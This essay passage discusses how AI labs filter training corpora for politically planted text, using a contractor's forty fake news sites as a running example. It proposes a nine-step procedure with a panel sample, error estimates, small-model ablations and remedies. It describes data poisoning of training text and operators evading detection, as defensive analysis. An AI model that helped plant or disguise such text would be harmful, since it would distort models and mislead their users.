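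The summary is mainly useful to copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. It doesn't show which pages a filter removed. If the farmer's website isn't on the list, it may have been too small, the crawler may never have visited it, or a filter may have removed it. A developer that relies on Common Crawl can probably name the archive as a public dataset without saying which pages it kept.

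The template asks how a developer removes illegal content and gives blocklists and classifiers as examples of methods. A general description is enough, and the question doesn't cover lawful text that a lab considers fake or too political. Tilde could have answered it without mentioning the four subjects it deleted from its Russian data.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, comes slightly closer. It requires generative AI developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether it contains personal information. They must also say whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. That requirement would cover Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's corpus. But a lab that had deleted every page about wind farms might well satisfy it by saying "we removed low-quality and harmful content."

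xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case went on. A company's exact method for cleaning data could help a competitor, but the law doesn't require companies to disclose it. It's much harder to see the commercial value of keeping secret whether a company removes text on particular political subjects.

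Outsiders can find out what a filter removed only if the corpus is fully open, and even then only indirectly. Olmo 3's developers published their training text and the code that produced it. Common Crawl is also public, so an outsider can run the same filters on a sample of its pages and examine the ones that fail. This takes some skill and computing power, but no permission. Site owners can sometimes check more easily. In 2023 The Washington Post published a tool for searching the websites in Google's C4 corpus, though a site could be missing for many reasons.

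The leading commercial labs don't publish their corpora, partly because of copyright and competition. The Oversight Board has asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, including during training. Companies could disclose these requests without releasing any training data.

### Obstacles to appeals over training data

Better disclosure would let critics find a bad filter, but it wouldn't give the farmer a way to appeal. Nearly every step he could take against Facebook depends on something an AI lab doesn't have.

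A lab usually can't notify an author whose text it removes, because it doesn't know who the author is. Text extraction may already have deleted the name, and a web address isn't a reliable way to contact someone. The number of removed documents is also enormous. Olmo 3's blocklist and text rules alone removed about 214 billion, most of them junk. Even the Digital Services Act doesn't require a platform to notify people whose contact details it lacks, and a lab lacks them for almost every author.

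He also has no account with the lab. Facebook knows which user published a post and can let only that user appeal. A lab would need proof that the person appealing wrote the text. The owner of a website can prove that he controls it, but somebody who left a comment on a newspaper's site six years ago probably can't prove the comment is his. The contractor controls all forty of his sites and could appeal on behalf of each invented editor. Asking for identity documents would stop some of this, but it would also deter the dissident with the pen name.

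A Facebook user can see that a post is gone and that nobody is replying to it. The farmer couldn't point to any effect even if he learned of the removal, because a single post among billions of documents has no measurable influence on a model's output about wind farms. Removing many similar posts, however, harms everyone who shares the opinion or asks the model about it. An appeal over one document is a poor way to find such a pattern, much as the Board's 65 decisions reveal little about the millions Meta makes. Somebody who suspects that a filter removes too many posts by opponents of wind farms needs figures on the filter's errors, which the farmer doesn't have.

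Meta has seven days to restore a post after the Board rules, but if the farmer won his appeal, he would have to wait for the lab's next corpus. Even then, the filters could remove his post again unless the lab had corrected the rule that removed it the first time.

Some authors would be glad that the lab had removed their writing. News organizations have blocked crawlers because they want payment, and many artists and novelists object to AI training. Other people have deleted posts that remain in old crawls. If a lab restored everything its filter had wrongly classified as fake, it would put some of these people's writing back into the corpus against their wishes. An appeal by the author avoids this problem, but a correction the lab makes on its own initiative or at a political group's request doesn't. The lab would need to check separately whether a text is authentic and whether its author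 wants the lab to use it.

Published rules create a different problem, because the people who plant text can read them too. If the contractor learned that a lab looks for sites that share a server address, he would pay for forty addresses. A detailed explanation of why his appeal failed would help him even more. Even without such help, the teenagers in Arizona reworded their messages to get past Facebook's detection.

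This is a good reason to keep some detection methods secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the rule itself. Facebook publishes its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior without listing every signal its investigators use. A lab could likewise say that it removes networks with hidden operators and never excludes text for the opinion it expresses. Knowing this wouldn't help the contractor much, since he would still have to hide his forty sites' common owner. Secrecy is also less useful after a lab has exposed a network, because the operator will soon notice that his sites are on a public blocklist.

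## A filtering procedure for an AI lab, step by step

An AI lab can't offer the farmer the kind of appeal Facebook does, but it can check a whole filter before using it and let critics see the results. People who dislike the outcome would then have some reason to accept that the lab reached it fairly.

### What would make a filter legitimate

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what people with power over others use it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Removing planted text is a good answer to the "what" question. On the "how" question, which is about procedure, Lazar holds that powerful people should use no more power than their purpose requires, follow clear rules that they announce in advance, and treat like cases alike. They should also show people the evidence behind an adverse decision and let them challenge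 the decision. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether the powerful are doing all this.

Lazar, a philosopher, mainly discusses systems that govern people, such as those that inform bail decisions or police social media. A training filter is a less obvious case because it doesn't stop the farmer from posting. But if several large models learned from a corpus without one side's arguments, public debate could change a lot even though no single removal mattered. In cases like this, Lazar thinks the powerful should explain the whole system. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reads Lazar as also requiring proof that the training data is appropriate evidence for the system's decisions.

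The "who" question, about who has the right to govern, is harder for a lab. Lazar thinks this right comes from democratic authorization, which no AI company has and a good procedure can't supply.

Douek also favors examining whole systems. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes platforms moving from judging individual posts to balancing interests across the system. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that giving users more and more individual appeals produces "accountability theatre", because the important decisions, such as how many mistakes an automated filter may make, come earlier. According to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), Douek would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying. A lab that sells to a gas company has a similar reason to keep its sales staff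 away from decisions about wind-farm posts.

Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, objects in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that this presents a false choice and could endanger protections that advocates fought hard to win for individuals. She has a point, since one person's complaint can reveal a mistake that affects thousands. A lab should examine both the system as a whole and individual complaints.

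No procedure will make a filter perfectly neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even inaction favors the stronger side. For example, a lab that leaves the contractor's forty sites in its corpus favors whoever can pay for forty sites. The paper proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, mostly in a model's answers, but two also suit filters. "Uniform neutrality" means treating similar requests alike whatever their politics, and "system transparency" means telling users about a system's biases and where they come from.

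### What labs publish now

Labs publish very little about political filtering. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the EU's template, names Common Crawl as a source and describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety", but mentions no filter for planted or political text. The template calls for the main websites OpenAI crawled, but the company lists only categories, such as "legal and government resources". It is more specific about piracy, naming a US government list of pirate markets that it uses when deciding which sites to exclude, so a lab can name an outside blocklist.

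Other companies are similarly vague. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers listed Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so outsiders can't tell which pages those providers could have used. The group's later *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries, and EU officials are investigating whether companies have complied. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave only broad descriptions in their first California disclosures.

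The companies publish much more about their models' answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. Anthropic compares how a model handles requests from opposing sides and reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier round, competitors' scores ranged from 66 percent for Llama 4 to 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

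Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic partly addressed this by having OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for neutral-sounding answers that didn't do what the user asked.

Good scores on these tests don't show that the filters were fair. A model could write equally long and polite answers for both sides of the wind-farm dispute and still lack the facts that one side would cite.

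US government buyers could already ask about this. The OMB memo on "unbiased" AI lets agencies request details of anything a vendor did in training that affects factual accuracy, and of any changes it made to comply with another government's rules. These questions are optional, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish the answers.

### One filter and nine steps

Suppose a lab's filter flags 200,000 documents as planted by the contractor. Of these, 120,000 are articles on the forty sites that investigators have traced to him. The other 80,000 are comments on other people's websites that repeat passages from his articles within a day of publication. The lab must decide whether to remove all 200,000.

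Parts of the procedure below have precedents, but no lab appears to have tried the whole of it.

| Step | Closest precedent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rule in terms of behavior | Meta's rule against fake networks | Tried on platforms |
| 2. Record the evidence of deception | VIGINUM's report on the Pravda network | Tried by investigators |
| 3. Ask whether the opposite message would get the same treatment | Paired political prompts for chatbots | Tried on answers, a proposal for filters |
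| 4. Have a politically mixed panel check a sample | Balanced groups that rated news sites for researchers | Tried in research, a proposal for filters |
| 5. Train small models with and without the text | Graf and colleagues' planted-text experiment | Tried in research |
| 6. Choose the narrowest remedy | Removal of duplicates | Some remedies are routine, others are proposals |
| 7. Publish the rule and results | Tilde's account of its topic filter | Tried in part |
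| 8. Hear challenges to the rule or a whole source | Douek's plan for grouped complaints | Proposal |
| 9. Set an expiry date | The two-year limit on OMB's memo | Tried in government, a proposal for filters |

### The rule and the evidence

The lab might adopt this rule: "We exclude text if its operator invented the authors or secretly controls several sources that appear independent." The rule should also list what doesn't count as evidence, including the opinion expressed, factual errors and resemblance to known fakes.

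For each source, the lab then records how it knows about the deception. The entry for the forty sites might cite a shared server, an invoice from the gas client and photographs of reporters who don't exist. It should also date the evidence, because a site can change hands. The lab keeps the address and crawl date of every document it removes so it can find the text again.

The evidence about the comments is much weaker. The comments repeat the contractor's words and appeared soon after he published them, but a neighbor who agreed with an article might have copied it too. The lab should record their authors as unknown, not as part of the network.

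### The opposite-message test

Before going further, the lab asks whether it would remove content produced by the same conduct if the message were reversed. Suppose a wind company secretly ran forty local news sites with invented reporters. The lab would presumably block them, so its decision about the contractor's sites passes this test.

The comments are a less clear case. Environmental groups often give supporters a paragraph to paste under news stories. If the lab's staff would see those pasted comments as ordinary campaigning, they can't treat copying by wind-farm opponents as proof that the comments are fake.

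A lab can also automate this test. A language model reverses the argument in both the contractor's articles and the flagged comments, leaving dates and web addresses unchanged. The lab rebuilds the filter from the reversed articles and runs it on the reversed comments. If the original filter flagged 1,000 comments but the rebuilt one flags only 700 of the reversed versions, the argument is probably affecting the result. Rewriting can also change the style, so a small gap would be weak evidence.

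A filter can pass the test and still be unjustified. Tilde's topic filter would pass easily, because it removes both sides' writing on a subject. A lab could also treat every network it finds alike but look for networks on only one side, so it needs to record where it searched as well as what it found.

### Checking 1,000 documents

Next, the lab draws 1,000 of the 200,000 flagged documents at random and gives them to a panel that includes supporters of wind farms, opponents and people with no strong view. The panel decides only whether each author is who they appear to be, not whether wind farms ruin wells.

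The panel needs evidence beyond the text itself, such as site ownership, older pages by the same author or a reply from the website's editor. The lab could show members this evidence before the message, to keep their opinions of the message out of their judgments. Members shouldn't count an obvious pen name against an author. If three people spend 20 minutes on each document, the whole check takes 1,000 hours, which a large lab can afford.

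Suppose the panel finds that 70 of the 1,000 documents are genuine:

- Share of the sample: 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7%
- Standard error: √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points
- 95% range: 7% ± (1.96 × 0.8) ≈ 5.4% to 8.6%
- Genuine documents among the 200,000: about 10,800 to 17,200

The range accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the panel or documents it can't resolve. If another 40 documents were unresolved and all turned out to be genuine, the share would rise to 11 percent, or 22,000 documents. The panel also can't use this sample to estimate how much planted text the filter missed. For that, it would have to check documents that the filter let through.

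The lab should decide how many mistakes it will accept before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to call whatever it finds acceptable. Suppose it had set a limit of 2 percent. The filter as a whole fails, but a breakdown shows where the problem lies:

| Group | Flagged | In the sample | Genuine in the sample | Estimated genuine in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on the forty sites | 120,000 | 600 | 4 (0.7%) | 800 |
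| Comments on other sites | 80,000 | 400 | 66 (16.5%) | 13,200 |

The four genuine articles in the sample might be letters from residents that the contractor printed to make his sites look real. Because there are only four, the true total could be from about 200 to 2,000, but even the top of that range is below the limit. Removing the comments would do nearly all the damage.

### What the text does to a model

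The lab can now find out how much the planted text matters by training small models on different versions of the corpus. It trains one model on the full corpus, a second without the 200,000 planted documents, and a third without 200,000 other documents about energy, chosen at random. The third model shows how much of any change comes from having less text on the subject. The lab should repeat each run, because small models trained on the same data can give different answers.

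The lab should test the models before and after assistant training, because that training removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' experiment. It should also check what the filtered model has lost. If the model can no longer explain why a farmer might worry about his well, the filter has removed too much.

Tilde considered such comparisons too expensive for its own model. Comparing small models is far cheaper, but they are an imperfect guide to larger ones because assistant training may remove more of the effect from larger models.

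The results should affect only the choice of remedy. The contractor's reporters are invented whether or not they persuade a model. If a lab classified speech as fake because it moved the model in a direction the lab disliked, the lab would be choosing a political side.

### Choosing a remedy

Lazar's requirement to use the least power necessary means that removal shouldn't be automatic. A lab has at least five options:

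| Remedy | Effect on genuine text caught by mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Loses all of it | Mistakes are costly |
| Lower weight | Keeps some of it | Outsiders can't see it |
| Source labels | Keeps it, with a warning | A wrong label misleads the model |
| Added independent text | Keeps it | Somebody must choose the publishers |
| Limits on duplicates | Keeps at least one copy | Reworded copies get through |

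Lowering a document's weight means using it less often in training. If each flagged document had a one-in-ten chance of inclusion, about 1,400 of the estimated 14,000 genuine ones would remain. Platforms do something similar when they show a post to fewer people, and regulators give this practice almost no attention, according to Pluralistic. A lab that lowers weights should report this as it would report removals.

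A source label is a line added before a text to describe its source, for example by noting that the site's owner is hidden. The model might learn to treat such text as less reliable while still learning its contents. Labeling is the least proven of the five remedies, and mislabeling a real newspaper could be worse than deleting it, because the model would learn that the newspaper was fake.

Instead of deleting anyone's words, the lab could add text by paying for the archives of real local newspapers, which would give the model better information about the wells. But choosing newspapers is also a political decision, so the lab needs a rule for that too, such as offering the same terms to every paper in the county with a named owner and reporters.

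Limits on duplicates are the best general defense against flooding because they don't require the lab to judge the message. The lab keeps one copy of a repeated article, no matter who repeated it. It should keep the earliest known copy rather than the most recently crawled one, so that the farmer's original survives and the contractor's copy doesn't. A stronger limit would cap how much text any one operator can contribute on a subject, which would also catch some reworded articles if the lab knows which sites the same operator runs.

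In this example, the lab should block the forty sites but keep any residents' letters it can identify. It should also keep the comments but limit repeated passages. This reduces the estimated loss of genuine documents from 14,000 to about 800 at most, and removes most of the advantage the contractor gained by repeating himself.

### Publication, challenges and an expiry date

The lab then publishes its rule, the forty addresses, the panel's error rates, the results from the small models and the remedy it chose. It should also disclose any government request that led to the filter. Douek proposes that platforms publish annual plans explaining the purpose of their rules and how they will guard against mistakes. A lab could adapt this by publishing its rule before it builds a corpus and the results afterward.

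Challenges should go to people who didn't build the filter and don't report to those who did. Douek's proposal for "aggregated claims" is useful here because reviewers would look at all decisions of one type over a certain period instead of a single post. Suppose the owner of a small newspaper complains that the lab blocked her site because it shares a server with the contractor's. The reviewers would check every site the lab blocked for that reason. If a cheap hosting company turned out to serve a dozen honest newspapers, they could correct the rule and restore all of them in the next corpus. Advocacy groups should be able to bring such challenges too, since the farmer will probably never know he has grounds for one.

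Finally, each rule should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the lab renews it with fresh evidence. Expiry dates are easy to extend, as the EU's temporary ban on RT shows, and the director of OMB can extend its memo without anyone else's approval. So a lab should require someone outside the filtering team to approve each renewal.

### Labs as private editors

A lab could object that it is a private publisher and owes nobody an explanation for its choices. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the challenges, but the majority also discussed the First Amendment (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). It wrote that choosing which third-party speech to include in a compilation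 "is expressive activity of its own" (quoted by EFF).

Truth on the Market (2024) also concludes from the opinion that the protection applies even if a company excludes very little, and that the government can't override it just to produce a better balance of ideas. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the opinion more narrowly, as mainly protecting curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines.

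It isn't obvious how this applies to a training corpus. Almost nobody reads a corpus the way users read a social media feed, and a model doesn't present the corpus as a collection. Still, a lab that filters under a written content policy would have a respectable argument even on McBrien's reading.

A court might therefore object to a law that required all nine steps. According to Past Paper Hero's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the Eleventh Circuit had found Florida's notice and explanation requirements likely to chill protected speech. This procedure is less burdensome because it doesn't require a notice for every document, but a court might still object to some of it.

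None of this prevents a lab from adopting the steps voluntarily. Critics have no reason to think a choice was fair just because the lab had a legal right to make it. It would also be awkward for a company to defend its filter in court as an expression of its own views while telling customers that its chatbot is neutral.

### Procedure as decoration

A more serious objection is that the steps would make a political choice look scientific. In a Jotwell review of douek's article, the legal scholar Ari Waldman supports her approach but warns of "performative theatre", in which companies complete the paperwork without changing what they do. A lab could choose a filter for political reasons and then commission a panel to approve it.

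The lab would still have to make some political choices, such as deciding that hidden ownership matters more than paid advocacy and choosing whether to investigate wind-farm opponents or supporters first. The procedure can make those choices visible.

A good sign that a procedure is real rather than decorative is that it sometimes stops the lab from doing what it wanted. In the example, the 2 percent limit stopped the lab from removing 80,000 of the 200,000 documents it wanted to remove. If a lab's filters passed every check for years, critics would be right to suspect the checks. They could test the checks by choosing a second sample themselves and having their own reviewers examine it.

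### Helping attackers

If the lab published its evidence file, the contractor might learn how investigators found his sites. Platforms have the same worry. Douek notes that security teams, not ordinary moderators, handle takedowns based on behavior and keep their methods secret. Pluralistic calls this "security through obscurity".

A lab has an advantage over a platform because it can wait until a corpus is finished before publishing its list of blocked sites. By then the contractor can't change its text, so publishing the list doesn't weaken that corpus. The lab could show the signals it still uses to find new networks only to the panel, under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders would then have to trust the panel about those signals, which makes the choice of members more important.

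### Who picks the panel

Anthropic has already met this problem, when it asked three outside groups to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas (2026) objected that all three had received significant funding from left-leaning organizations. But the article also describes one group as a center-right think tank and says that another received center-right grants as well. Still, a panel can't do its job if one side distrusts it from the start, even when the distrust is partly unfair.

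Funding is only one way to capture a panel. A lab might stop inviting members who find too many mistakes, and a government might threaten the members' employers. Fixed terms and payment in advance would help protect members from pressure by the lab, though probably not by the government. The lab could also let organizations on each side of the dispute nominate members and fill the remaining places by lottery. For Russian text, the lab would need Russian speakers who disagree about the war, because a panel of American Democrats and Republicans would miss the relevant disagreements.

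The lab should publish how often the members disagreed and along what lines. If wind-farm supporters and opponents agreed on 960 of the 1,000 documents, it would be hard to argue that either side had captured the panel, and critics could concentrate on the other 40. If the two groups disagreed on 300, the lab's evidence of deception was too weak to justify removing those documents.
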